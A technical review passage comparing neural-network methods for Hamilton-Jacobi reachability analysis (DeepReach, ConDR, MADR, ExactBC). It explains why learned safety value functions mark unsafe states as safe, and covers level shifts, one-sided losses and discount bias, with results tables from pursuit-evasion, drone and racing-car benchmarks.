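Givens and colleagues provide the most useful counts of false-safe states because they report the two kinds of error separately and repeat the training from different random starts. They compare four ways of training a sine network of the same size as the original DeepReach network. One is the later version of DeepReach, which is exact at τ = 0. Another is their own method, ConDR, which uses a one-sided loss to push the learned value below the true one.

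*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds labels from simulated control to DeepReach's loss. From a random state, the algorithm simulates many random control sequences, keeps the best one and searches again around it, while the disturbance follows the gradient of the current network. The smallest margin on the best run becomes the label. A second set of labels comes from a search over disturbances while the control follows the network. If a simulation ends before the horizon, the network's value at the end point stands in for the remaining time. The fourth method, ConDR-MADR, combines these labels with ConDR's loss.

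Givens and colleagues trained every network for 15,000 iterations on a one-second horizon. On Air3D, they trained five copies per method and checked them against a level-set solution on an 81 × 81 × 81 grid. On Air6D, which describes the same pursuit with six variables, they trained three copies and used the random states described earlier. The table gives averages over the copies at the full horizon.

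| System | Network | Intersection over union | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | States with V_θ above V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 0.59% | 34% |
| Air3D | MADR | 0.952 | 2.66% | 0.21% | 56% |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.71% | 4% |
| Air3D | ConDR-MADR | 0.963 | 1.72% | 0.20% | 26% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 0.950 | 1.23% | 0.32% | 53% |
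| Air6D | MADR | 0.933 | 1.96% | 0.40% | 47% |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.924 | 0.06% | 0.65% | 1% |
| Air6D | ConDR-MADR | 0.936 | 0.23% | 0.52% | 7% |

The false-safe rates are shares of the unsafe set, which is consistent with the overlap scores. On Air3D, the true tube fills 8.63 per cent of the box. MADR misses 2.66 per cent of the tube, so the part it finds fills 8.40 per cent of the box. Its false-unsafe states fill another 0.19 per cent. The overlap score is therefore 8.40/(8.63 + 0.19) = 0.952, the reported value.

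On Air3D, MADR has a better overlap score than DeepReach, so a researcher choosing between them by overlap would pick MADR, even though it is the more dangerous of the two. MADR mislabels twelve times as many unsafe states as DeepReach does, but it mislabels enough fewer safe states that its wrong labels fill 0.42 per cent of the box in total, against 0.56 per cent for DeepReach.

The simulated labels are a plausible cause of MADR's false-safe states. In a pursuit game, a simulated run can have a margin above the true value, because a pursuer steered by an imperfect network may not be the worst one possible. Adding the labels to ConDR raised its false-safe rate from 0.09 to 1.72 per cent on Air3D and from 0.06 to 0.23 per cent on Air6D, even though MADR's loss has an extra penalty for marking a state safe when its simulated run was not. Comparing the labels with the grid would settle whether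 they are the cause.

The share of states where the learned value exceeds the true value is a poor predictor of the false-safe rate, because it covers the whole box, not just the states near the boundary. On Air6D, DeepReach's value is too high at more states than MADR's, yet DeepReach has fewer false-safe states.

For most of these comparisons, the differences between methods are much larger than the variation between copies. ConDR's result on Air3D is less certain. Four of its five copies had no false-safe states, so the average of 0.09 per cent comes entirely from the fifth, which must have had a rate of about 0.45 per cent, twice DeepReach's average. An engineer who trains only one network could get one with a similar rate.

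### Raising the threshold

The direct remedy for false-safe states is a level shift, which accepts a state as safe only if V_θ exceeds some δ > 0. If V_θ never overestimates the true value by more than δ, the shift removes every false-safe state. It also moves the boundary into the region labelled safe by about δ/|∇V_θ| everywhere, including where the network was already right.

When the true values are available, researchers can move a network's threshold until its false-safe rate meets a target. Givens and colleagues did this for each network, then measured how conservative it had become by recording how much of the box its unsafe set filled.

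| System | Network | Volume at 5% false-safe | Volume at 3% | Volume at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D (true tube 8.63%) | DeepReach | 8.54% | 8.76% | 9.00% |
| | MADR | 8.35% | 8.56% | 8.86% |
| | ConDR | 8.27% | 8.50% | 8.82% |
| | ConDR-MADR | 8.22% | 8.44% | 8.84% |
| Air6D (true tube 7.36%) | DeepReach | 7.16% | 7.34% | 7.60% |
| | MADR | 7.20% | 7.43% | 7.79% |
| | ConDR | 7.16% | 7.36% | 7.63% |
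| | ConDR-MADR | 7.11% | 7.30% | 7.54% |

Some of these thresholds are below zero. DeepReach on Air3D already meets all three targets without a shift, so matching them meant lowering its threshold. MADR on Air3D needed a higher threshold to get from 2.66 to 1 per cent, which enlarged its unsafe set by about 3 per cent.

Stricter targets for the false-safe rate mislabel more safe states as unsafe for each unsafe state they correct. Lowering MADR's false-safe rate on Air3D from 5 to 3 per cent mislabels about 0.2 safe states for each unsafe state corrected. Between 3 and 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.7. On Air6D, the ratios are 0.6 and 1.4. The ratio rises because the last false-safe states have the highest learned values, and the whole boundary has to move far enough to include them.

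At the 1 per cent target on Air6D, DeepReach's unsafe set is slightly smaller than ConDR's, so shifting DeepReach's threshold works as well there as ConDR's training. The table does not cover rates as low as the 0.06 per cent that ConDR reaches without shifting its threshold.

Without the true values, an engineer has to choose δ from indirect evidence. Lin and Bansal set δ using simulated collisions. Each round simulates at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) starting states drawn from those still accepted, and the rounds continue until one has no collisions. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the accepted states is then unsafe. They chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 simulations per round.

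*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives a guarantee of the same form using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns results on a random sample into a bound for new states drawn in the same way. Both guarantees limit the share of unsafe states among those accepted, but don't limit where those states are. DeepReach's false-safe states on Air3D make up about 0.02 per cent of the states it marks safe, so its labels would meet a limit of 0.1 per cent without any shift, and an entire sliver at the tip of the tube could remain mislabelled as safe.

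Bounding the value error avoids this weakness but enlarges the unsafe set much more. If the network's residual errs in the unsafe direction by at most ε everywhere, the learned value can exceed the true value by at most ε times the horizon, plus an allowance if the network can also exceed the margin. Givens and colleagues estimated ε as a level that covers 99 per cent of 200,000 random states and times. The resulting shift enlarged DeepReach's unsafe set on Air3D to 11.6 per cent of the box and MADR's to 16.2 per cent, nearly twice the true volume. On Air6D, MADR's grew to 25.1 per cent, more than three times the true volume. ConDR's grew to 9.7 per cent on Air3D and 9.4 per cent on Air6D.

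Solanki and colleagues use an automated solver to prove an error bound that holds at every state and time. For a double integrator and a network of only 16 units, the smallest bound they could prove was 0.243, and the final successful proof took about an hour and a half. Their bound assumes the worst residual applies along the whole of every trajectory, so one small region of high loss increases the correction everywhere.

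A global shift is especially wasteful when the errors are local, as they are at the rounded tip of the car's arch. If the network is exact everywhere else and its value rises past the tip as steeply as the true value, removing the false-safe sliver takes a shift of about 0.027. The boundary of the unsafe positions is about 2.1 metres long for each heading, so the shift discards roughly 0.056 square metres of safe positions, about 30 times the 0.0019 square metres of false-safe positions it removes.

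Lin and Bansal had the same problem with a deliberately undertrained version of this car's network. The shift was 0.37, more than the obstacle's radius, mostly because of errors near one heading. They then trained a second network to predict how badly each starting state would fail, divided the states into ten groups by that prediction and computed a separate shift for each group. The resulting safe set was 35 per cent larger than with the single shift.

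With full training, the single shift for the car was −0.0016, which slightly enlarged the safe set. For a three-car system with nine state variables, a single shift removed 26 per cent of the states the network had marked safe. Lin and Bansal used a single shift there because good groups are hard to choose in advance when there are many variables.

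## Why the training loss leaves values too high

A level shift corrects a network whose values are too high, but it does not remove the cause. Since DeepReach learns only from the equation, the cause must lie in the residuals that remain after training and in the points that training did not sample.

### From a residual to an error in value

Suppose that V_θ never exceeds the margin l, equals l at τ = 0 and has a residual r of zero or more at every state and time. Start with τ seconds remaining and steer with the derived controller. The remaining time runs down as the state moves, so the learned value changes along the trajectory at the rate

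dV_θ/ds = ∇V_θ · f − ∂V_θ/∂τ ≥ H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂τ = r

with equality when the disturbance is at its worst. Because r is not negative, the learned value never falls. The margin is always at least as large as the learned value, so the smallest margin on the trajectory is at least V_θ(x, τ), the learned value at the start. The true value is the smallest margin under the best control, so it cannot be lower than that, and V_θ ≤ V. The comparison principle is the general form of this argument and also covers functions with creases.

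If r can go as low as −δ, the learned value can fall along the trajectory, but by at most δ every second. Over τ seconds this gives

V_θ(x, τ) ≤ V(x, τ) + δτ

Givens and colleagues prove the same bound by subtracting δτ from V_θ. The subtraction leaves the gradient unchanged and raises the residual r by δ, so the new function has r ≥ 0 and cannot exceed V.

The braking problem shows how the residual adds up. Suppose a network has learned the values for a vehicle that decelerates at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. Over a long horizon V_θ = x − v²/20, so at 24 metres and 20 metres per second the learned value is +4, while the true value is −1. The gradient is (1, −v/10), which gives H = −v + 0.8v = −0.2v. The value no longer changes with the horizon, so r is also −0.2v, or −4 at 20 metres per second. Multiplying the size of this residual by the stopping time of 2.5 seconds gives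 a bound of 10, which is twice the actual error of 5 because the residual shrinks as the vehicle slows. Integrating 0.2v over the stopping time gives 0.2 times the braking distance of 25 metres, which equals the actual error.

Jang and Xiao prove a general version of this sum for problems without disturbance. If V_θ respects the margin but exceeds the true value by b at some state, the negative residuals along the derived controller's trajectory from that state add up to at least b in magnitude. An excessive value therefore always produces negative residuals on that trajectory, but possibly nowhere else.

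The training loss does not distinguish this network from one that errs the other way. Suppose another network has learned a braking deceleration of 6.67 metres per second squared, so that V_θ = x − 0.075v² and r = +0.2v. At 29 metres and 20 metres per second it returns −1 where the true value is +4, which makes the state false-unsafe. Both networks miss the equation by 4 at that speed, so they have the same absolute loss and the same squared loss there. Squared residuals cannot cancel because they are never negative, although Jang and Xiao write that a squared loss cancels positive residuals against negative ones. Because the loss treats both signs alike, errors of both signs remain after training, and DeepReach's values on Air6D were too high at 53 per cent of states.

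### Small averages and large exceptions

The bound requires a δ that holds at every state and time, but DeepReach's training lowers the average loss over random samples. A network with a residual of −1 in half a per cent of the box and zero elsewhere has an average loss of only 0.005, yet its δ is 1. The resulting error depends on how long a trajectory stays in the bad region. Crossing it in a hundredth of a second adds 0.01 to the error, while staying inside for the whole horizon adds the full δτ. Givens and colleagues estimated δ with the 99th percentile, which would be zero for this network because the bad region covers less than 1 per cent of the box.

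*Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a small loss does not guarantee a small error in some control problems with random noise. The paper considers losses that average the p-th power of the residual. If p is at most a quarter of the number of state variables, there is a problem for which smooth functions can match the boundary condition exactly and have arbitrarily small loss but arbitrarily large error. A squared loss has p = 2, so the result applies to it when there are eight or more state variables. Reachability equations have no noise term, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The paper's proposed remedy could still help. It uses an inner search to find the points with the largest residuals, then trains the network on those points.

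DeepReach has a convergence proof, but the proof's assumptions remove most of the difficulty. In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proves that the largest error in value over any bounded region of states goes to zero as the loss does. The loss in this theorem is the largest residual at any state and time, whereas Bansal and Tomlin minimised the average. Hofgard assumes that samples can estimate the largest residual to any accuracy. The proof also assumes that V is a classical solution, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and is continuous.

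Hofgard considers this last assumption unproblematic for Air3D. That is hard to reconcile with the creases in the boundary of the Air3D tube.

Penalizing the largest residual seems to help in practice. Hofgard took a DeepReach network that had trained for 100,000 iterations on the average loss and trained it for 1,000 more on an estimate of the largest residual. This took about five minutes and visibly improved the tube for vehicles that meet head-on, where the original network was poor. Solanki and colleagues combine the two objectives by adding the largest error in each batch to the average, with a weight of 10 per cent while the horizon grows and 30 per cent in the final phase.

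### Creases that cost almost nothing

Jang and Xiao show that one kind of error can only make the value too high, even though the loss ignores the sign of the residual. Their Proposition 4 covers problems without disturbance and Lipschitz functions, whose slopes are bounded. If such a function equals l at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation everywhere except on a set of measure zero (one without volume, such as the function's creases), it lies on or above the true value.

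Take a vehicle at distance y from a wall, approaching it at speed 1. The vehicle can also move sideways at any speed up to 1, so dy/dt = −1 and dx/dt = u with |u| ≤ 1. The margin is

l = c − |x| + k|y|, with c = −0.1 and k ≥ 1

This describes a wall with a V-shaped notch around x = 0 that does not go all the way through. At y = 0 the margin is −0.1 − |x|, which is negative for every x.

With a horizon of at least y, the vehicle always reaches the wall. The margin is smallest at that moment, because k|y| shrinks at least as fast as sideways motion can raise the margin. The best the driver can do is to steer towards x = 0, so the true value is

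V = c − max(|x| − y, 0)

This is never more than −0.1, so every state with y above 0 is unsafe.

The Hamiltonian is H = |p_x| − p_y, where p_x and p_y are the slopes in x and y. For the function W = c + y − |x|, p_x is −1 on the right and +1 on the left, and p_y is 1, so H = 0 on both sides. W does not change with the horizon, so its residual is also zero. It respects the margin because l − W = (k − 1)y. For horizons τ shorter than y, adding (k − 1)(y − τ) to W keeps the residual at zero and makes the function equal l at τ = 0.

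W therefore satisfies the equation everywhere in front of the wall except on creases, the most important of which is a sharp crest at x = 0. Yet W marks every state with |x| < y − 0.1 as safe. One unit in front of the notch, W is +0.9, while the true value is −0.1.

The wall consists of two overlapping wedges, one on the right with its tip at x = −0.1 and one on the left with its tip at x = +0.1. A vehicle could get past the right wedge alone by steering left, or past the left wedge alone by steering right. W is the smaller of the values for these two separate problems. It is too high because the vehicle cannot steer both ways at once. One method in Jang and Xiao's comparison takes the smallest single-obstacle value and overestimates the value for the same reason.

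A smooth network would have to round the crest, which explains why the error is upwards. Across the crest, the sideways slope passes from +1 through 0 to −1. Where the slope is 0, H = 0 − 1 = −1, so the residual is −1, which is on the optimistic side. The same happens at creases in any problem without disturbance. For each fixed control, the rate p · f is linear in the gradient, and H is the largest of these rates. At a gradient between those on the two sides of a crease, H is therefore at most the corresponding weighted average of its values on the two sides. If both sides have zero residual, any residual that rounding creates is negative.

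Where r ≤ 0, the comparison argument gives the reverse inequality. No control can make the learned value rise along a trajectory, and the learned value meets the margin by the end of the time horizon at the latest. Every control therefore leads to a state whose margin is no larger than the learned value at the start, so V ≤ V_θ.

The rounded crest adds very little to the loss. Suppose training samples states from the box |x| ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 over a one-second horizon, and the network rounds the crest with a parabola over a width of 0.01. The residual is nonzero only in that strip, which covers 0.5 per cent of the box, and it averages −0.5 there, so the average loss over the box is 0.0025. Yet the network marks about 40 per cent of the box as safe at the full horizon, when all of it is unsafe.

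Sharpening the crest to a width of 0.001 cuts the loss to 0.00025 but would hardly change the false values. Only about 33 of the 65,000 states in a DeepReach batch would fall in that strip.

This narrow strip causes a large error because the derived controller steers into it and stays there. From x = 0.3 and y = 1, the vehicle moves sideways for 0.3 seconds with a residual of zero, then follows the crest to the wall for 0.7 seconds with a residual of about −1. Integrated along this path, the residual has a magnitude of about 0.7, which matches the error at the start, where W is +0.6 and V is −0.1. Random samples are spread evenly over the box, so few of them fall in the strip where trajectories collect.

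In the later version of DeepReach, the crest can even be perfectly sharp, because V_θ = l + τ · O_θ and l already contains the term −|x|. For k = 1, W is the margin function, so a network with an output of zero reproduces it exactly. Pre-training starts the network close to this solution. Random samples land exactly on x = 0 with probability zero, so the average and maximum measured losses are both zero. The true value also has zero loss, so training could still find it, but the loss does not favour it over W. Hofgard's proof does not cover this version of DeepReach.

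Trained networks can settle on false creases. *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez et al., 2026) studied a pursuit game with a known solution. With one standard way of feeding the state to the network, all 30 runs reached a small residual but had wrong values over most of the domain. The paper also derives that a false crease adds to the loss in proportion to its width. Removing a crease once it has formed would temporarily create a large residual over a whole region, whereas sharpening it lowers the loss immediately.

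More samples near the crease do not solve the problem. In a one-dimensional experiment in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026), networks trained on the ordinary residual reached a loss of 3 × 10⁻⁸ but still had a largest error of 0.5, whether the samples were uniform or concentrated around the crease. A residual that compares values at points a fixed step apart reduced the largest error to between 0.07 and 0.10, but only when 30 per cent of the samples lay in a band a few steps wide. With uniform samples, the largest error was still 0.49.

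*Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (2024) introduced residuals of this kind to steer training towards the viscosity solution. For the wall, the slope at the crest is +1 from the left and −1 from the right, so the Lax–Friedrichs formula from grid solvers, with α = 1, gives Ĥ = −1 − 1 = −2. Every sample less than one step from the crest has a negative residual, and sharpening the crest does not narrow this band. A larger step makes samples more likely to land in the band but makes the solution less accurate. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) therefore starts with a large step and reduces it in stages.

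Proposition 4 fails when there is a disturbance. In the game that Jimenez and colleagues studied, the value is the time until capture. The pursuer is faster than the evader, so its minimum outweighs the evader's maximum in the Hamiltonian. A rounded crease therefore has a positive residual, and the false solutions lie below the true value. These errors would be conservative if the safety goal were the evader's survival. In Air3D, the evader's turning raises the Hamiltonian and the pursuer's turning lowers it, but neither always outweighs the other, so the theory predicts no consistent direction of error.

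### Training with a one-sided loss

If false-safe states arise because the loss treats positive and negative residuals alike, a loss that penalises only the optimistic side should reduce them. Givens and colleagues tested this with ConDR. The main term of its loss is the average of max(ε − r, 0), which is zero wherever the residual r is at least ε. The safety margin ε, set to 0.02 for Air3D, allows for small training errors before r becomes negative.

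ConDR also changes the form of the network to

V_θ = l − τ · softplus(O_θ)

where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. This guarantees V_θ ≤ l, which the δτ bound requires and DeepReach's formula does not provide. The DeepReach networks exceeded the margin by up to 0.018 on Air3D.

The one-sided term alone has a useless solution. If the network returns l − Kτ with a large enough constant K, the residual is at least ε everywhere and the loss is zero, but nearly every state gets a negative value. A second term, the average of min(|r − ε|, l − V_θ), rules out this solution because the minimum is zero only where the residual equals ε or the value equals the margin l. A third term with a small weight discourages residuals above ε and helps the optimisation.

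Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation min{l − V, r − ε} = 0, called V_ε, satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper limit follows from the comparison principle, because V_ε has a residual of at least ε. The lower limit holds because subtracting ετ from the true value V raises its residual by ε, so V − ετ satisfies both shifted inequalities and cannot exceed V_ε. On a one-second horizon, the exact solution V_ε is therefore at most 0.02 below the true value, compared with a collision distance of 0.25.

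Givens and colleagues then added and removed the parts of ConDR on Air3D, training five copies of each version. The collision rates come from the same filtered runs as DeepReach's 4.6 per cent, which all started from truly safe states. A violation means that V_θ exceeded l or r was negative.

| Loss | V_θ ≤ l guaranteed | ε | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | States with V_θ above V | Samples with a violation | Collisions |
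|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided (DeepReach) | no | – | 0.22% | 0.59% | 34% | 25% | 4.6% |
| Two-sided | yes | – | 0.14% | 0.35% | 9% | 23% | 1.9% |
| One-sided term only | yes | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 34.8% |
| One-sided and anti-collapse terms | yes | 0 | 0.02% | 0.83% | 8% | 17% | 2.2% |
| All three terms | yes | 0 | 0.21% | 0.35% | 6% | 26% | 1.3% |
| One-sided and anti-collapse terms | yes | 0.02 | 0.14% | 1.06% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
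| All three terms | no | 0.02 | 1.07% | 0.68% | 27% | 17% | 9.0% |
| All three terms (ConDR) | yes | 0.02 | 0.09% | 0.71% | 4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With only the one-sided term, the value function collapsed as expected and labelled every state unsafe. This version had no false-safe states, but its collision rate was 34.8 per cent, nearly twice the 17.8 per cent without a filter. The derived controller was always active, and the gradient of the collapsed value function evidently did little to help it escape the pursuer.

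Changing the form of the network reduced excessive values more than the one-sided loss did. Guaranteeing V_θ ≤ l while keeping the two-sided loss cut the share of states with values above the truth from 34 to 9 per cent. The full one-sided loss without this guarantee produced 1.07 per cent false-safe states, about five times DeepReach's rate. This fits the comparison argument, in which a nonnegative residual proves nothing if the value can exceed the margin.

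Setting ε to 0.02 greatly reduced violations and collisions, but its effect on labels is less clear. The false-safe rate fell from 0.21 to 0.09 per cent with all three terms, but rose from 0.02 to 0.14 per cent with two. ConDR's rate comes from a single copy, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The experiment supports combining a one-sided loss with a guaranteed margin, but it cannot test Proposition 4, because Air3D has a disturbance.

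Jang and Xiao ran a closer test on their car, which has no disturbance. Their network also guarantees V_θ ≤ l, up to a slight smoothing of the margin. Its loss penalises residuals below 0.02 and rewards a higher average value, which prevents the collapse in a different way from ConDR. They justify the reward by proving that the true value of a safe state is the supremum of the values that subsolutions give it, so raising a subsolution moves it towards the true value. The first half of training uses the ordinary two-sided loss to bring the network near the true value, and the second half uses the one-sided loss.

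A comparison network kept the two-sided loss to the end of training. It had a false-safe rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, and 0.14 per cent of its runs collided in the worst of five settings. The one-sided network had no false-safe states and no collisions. It mislabelled 0.89 per cent of the safe states as unsafe, slightly more than the 0.69 per cent with the two-sided loss. The collision counts are firmer evidence than the false-safe rates, because the rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ includes states within the grid tolerance.

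The one-sided loss did not always prevent unsafe states from being marked safe. In 17 of 18 runs with various designs, there were no false-safe states and no collisions. The remaining run combined the obstacles differently, and in the worst setting 1.98 per cent of its trajectories from states marked safe ended in a collision.

This comparison does not show that false creases caused the failures. A one-sided loss also reduces ordinary errors of the wrong sign, so it would have produced the same improvement even if false creases played no part. Jang and Xiao also trained separate DeepReach networks with the two-sided loss for individual scenes. After 2.4 minutes of training, seven of eight scenes had false-safe states beyond the grid tolerance. None did after 10 or 48 minutes. Up to 0.7 per cent of runs still collided in the worst setting, which Jang and Xiao attribute to the optimistic creases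 of Proposition 4. But these collisions began in states that the grid marked safe or that lay within its tolerance, so bad steering is at least as likely an explanation.

A one-sided loss does not remove the wall's false crest either. With a safety margin of ε, the function c + (1 − ε)y − |x| has a residual of exactly ε on both sides of the crest, so all three terms of ConDR's loss are zero there. For ε = 0.02, the function still gives a value of +0.88 one unit in front of the notch. Training averages the penalty over sampled states, and the crest contributes almost nothing to that average. Jang and Xiao argue that a one-sided penalty is at least b when the value is too high by b, but this applies to the total penalty along the trajectory.

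Jang and Xiao also address this problem more directly in two other parts of their method. They replace the sharp minimum over obstacle distances with a smooth one, which spreads a crest between two obstacles over several hundredths of a unit, so random samples can land on it. They also search for obstacle layouts and states with the most negative residuals and add the worst ones to the training data. Of two million new test points, 0.08 per cent had a negative residual with this search, compared with 0.22 per cent without it. Putting the same effort into extra random samples reduced the rate only to 0.16 per cent.

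Fewer negative residuals also meant fewer collisions for a quadrotor with ten state variables and no disturbance. Jang and Xiao trained one version with a target of 0.1 per cent negative residuals and another with a target of 0.01 per cent. The looser version collided between 2.5 and 15 times as often, depending on the setting. The stricter version marked slightly fewer states as safe. This is good evidence that negative residuals contribute to collisions, whether through wrong labels or bad steering.

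The guarantees do not carry over to any of these trained networks. The limits V − ετ and V apply to the exact solution of the shifted equation, but ConDR's networks violated an inequality at 1.2 per cent of sampled states on Air3D and 3 per cent on Air6D. Jang and Xiao also do not claim that their network is formally sound. The δτ bound applies to a trained network that satisfies the margin, but only if δ holds at every state and time, which no finite number of samples can establish.

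## How whole regions come to be marked safe

Rounded corners and small residuals usually shift the learned boundary only slightly. Much larger errors arise when training never carries information about failure from τ = 0 to longer horizons. In the extreme case, the network returns the current margin l at every horizon, so it marks every state outside the failure set as safe.

### How failure reaches longer horizons

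*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, by Feng, Qiu and Bansal, includes a problem small enough to work through by hand. A drone moves vertically between a floor at height 0 and a ceiling at 3 metres. Its state consists of its height z, its vertical speed v and a thrust gain K that stays constant during the flight:

dz/dt = v, dv/dt = K·u − 9.8, with u between −1 and +1

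Suppose K is 5 and the drone is at rest 1.5 metres above the floor. If the margin is the distance to the nearer surface, it is 1.5 metres, the largest possible value. But full thrust gives an upward acceleration of only 5 metres per second squared, against 9.8 for gravity. The drone therefore accelerates downwards at 4.8 metres per second squared and hits the floor after √(2 × 1.5/4.8) = 0.79 seconds.

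Its true value for a horizon of τ seconds is V = 1.5 − 2.4τ², which is +1.12 at 0.4 seconds, −0.04 at 0.8 seconds and −1.96 at 1.2 seconds. In the model, the drone falls through the floor, so the margin keeps decreasing after the crash.

The equation produces this decline in two stages. At τ = 0 the value depends only on height. Just below mid-height, its gradient with respect to height and speed is (1, 0), so H = v and the value starts to fall only for drones already moving down. This gives V a slope with respect to speed that starts at zero and grows in proportion to τ. Because gravity changes the speed, this slope adds −4.8τ to the Hamiltonian, and the value of a drone at rest starts to fall only once this term is present.

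Suppose the network returns l at every horizon. The equation then holds exactly wherever the drone is at rest or moving towards mid-height, which is half of the training box. In the other half, the error equals the drone's speed, so the average loss over the box is 1, which is not small. But the doomed drone at rest adds nothing to that loss, so training can correct its value only after correcting the values of nearby states with downward speed.

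### The drone and a racing car

Feng, Qiu and Bansal trained networks for gains between 0 and 12 and a horizon of 1.2 seconds, then compared them with a grid solution in which 26.22 per cent of the box was safe. Plain DeepReach had a mean squared error of 7.81, or a root-mean-square error of 2.8 metres, nearly twice the largest possible margin. The paper calls DeepReach's safe set "dramatically overoptimistic". The statistical test based on simulated collisions could not verify any part of that set.

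The remedy was to add labels from simulated control, using the same kind of repeated search as MADR. Runs from 300 starting states took about a second and produced about 10,000 labels, because later states on each run provided labels too. A label applies the outcome of a simulated run directly to the state where the run began, whereas the equation passes that outcome back only through the slopes of the value function.

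Training on these labels and the equation together reduced the mean squared error to 0.009, a root-mean-square error of about 9 centimetres. The verified safe set filled 24.62 per cent of the box, or 94 per cent of the true safe volume. A network trained on about 10 million labels without the equation had an error of 0.41 and no verifiable safe set. Its values were noisy, so bad steering may have caused many of the collisions that ruled out its safe set.

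The racing car in the same paper has seven state variables and must stay on a track at speeds of up to 8 metres per second. Plain DeepReach failed on it in the way described above. As training lengthened the horizon, its value function remained l, the distance to the edge of the track. At top speed the car needs at least 3.4 metres to stop, so it will leave the track if it is heading straight for the edge from one metre away. But l gives that state a value of +1, which marks it safe.

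Plain DeepReach again had no verifiable safe set, while the network with simulated labels had one that filled 76.08 per cent of the box. Seven variables are too many for a grid solution, so nobody knows how much of the true safe set this is. The verified volume was zero with 150,000 starting states, 53.4 per cent with 210,000 and 76.3 per cent with 300,000, and adding more states did not increase it further.

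Feng, Qiu and Bansal also tried keeping the labels but training on all horizons from the start instead of lengthening the horizon gradually. The drone's verified volume fell only slightly, to 23.50 per cent, but the volumes for the car and a 13-variable quadrotor fell to zero. Lengthening the horizon gradually therefore seems necessary for the harder problems, but it is not sufficient, because plain DeepReach did this and still failed.

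The paper attributes the mislabeling to stiff dynamics, complicated failure sets and the equation's weak training signal, but its experiments do not separate these causes. Neither problem has a disturbance, so the upward bias of functions that solve the equation almost everywhere could also contribute.

### What fixing the value at τ = 0 changed

If the values at long horizons depend on those at short ones, an obvious precaution is to make the starting values exact. Singh and colleagues did this with the formula V_θ = l + τ · O_θ, which they call ExactBC. They compared it with the original DeepReach and with a network of the form l + O_θ, which adds its output to the margin l but can differ from the margin at τ = 0.

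Two of the four problems are about avoiding failure. In one, a bicycle-like robot with five state variables moves among five obstacles, and in the other, three aircraft with nine variables in total must keep apart. The other two problems are about reaching a target. A rimless wheel, a simple model of walking, has to settle into a steady gait, and a rocket has to reach a landing zone. In the target problems the tube contains the good states, so the dangerous error is to include a state wrongly. The table gives the share of the box that passed verification at a 99.99 per cent safety level, averaged over five copies of each network.

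| Problem | Variables | DeepReach | l + O_θ | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

The gain came from making the value at τ = 0 exact, not from starting from the margin. The l + O_θ network also starts from the margin, but it did worse than DeepReach on three of the four problems.

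Singh and colleagues also checked their results on the two smallest problems against grid solutions. For the wheel, ExactBC recovered 98.1 per cent of the true tube and DeepReach 88.8 per cent. The rest were good states that the networks rejected, so ExactBC's higher figure reflects better performance but is little evidence of whether it makes fewer false claims of safety.

For the bicycle robot, the tube is the unsafe set, and the figures were 95.05 per cent for ExactBC and 92.39 per cent for DeepReach. If these figures measure overlap, ExactBC marked about 5 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and DeepReach about 7.6 per cent. This difference is uncertain because the grid was coarse, with only 12 nodes for each of two variables. The verified volumes differed much more, at 61.1 against 41.4 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that narrow gaps between the obstacles cause this larger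 difference, because bad values there force a large level shift everywhere.

Matching the boundary condition exactly does not ensure that a network learns which states fail over longer horizons. The plain DeepReach networks that failed on the drone and the racing car already used ExactBC's formula. The formula may even make it easier for the network to get stuck at l, because pre-training starts the network close to l.

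### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning computes safety values from individual simulated or recorded steps, usually without a fixed horizon. If x′ is the state one step after x, the true value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Repeatedly updating V with this equation may not lead to the true value, because low constants satisfy it too. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

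V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Every update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution from any starting guess. The drawback is that the present margin l(x) always counts towards the value, even when failure is certain.

Suppose that a vehicle has a margin of 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, after which the margin stays at −1. The true value is −1 throughout. The discounted value is also −1 at the failure, but one step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each further step multiplies the gap between the value and 1 by γ, which gives

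V = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.06 six steps before the failure and +0.04 seven steps before it. Every doomed state seven or more steps from failure is therefore marked safe, even if the network solves the discounted equation perfectly. The threshold rises to 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and to 693 with γ = 0.999. At 0.02 seconds per step, the three thresholds are 0.14, 1.4 and 14 seconds before failure.

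The result also depends on how negative the margin becomes. If it falls only to −0.1 at the failure, the value one step before is 1 − 1.1 × 0.9 = +0.01 for γ = 0.9, so even a state one step from failure looks safe. This could happen if a simulation stops at the moment of contact, before the margin becomes strongly negative. But margins usually shrink gradually before a collision, which makes the bias smaller than in this example.

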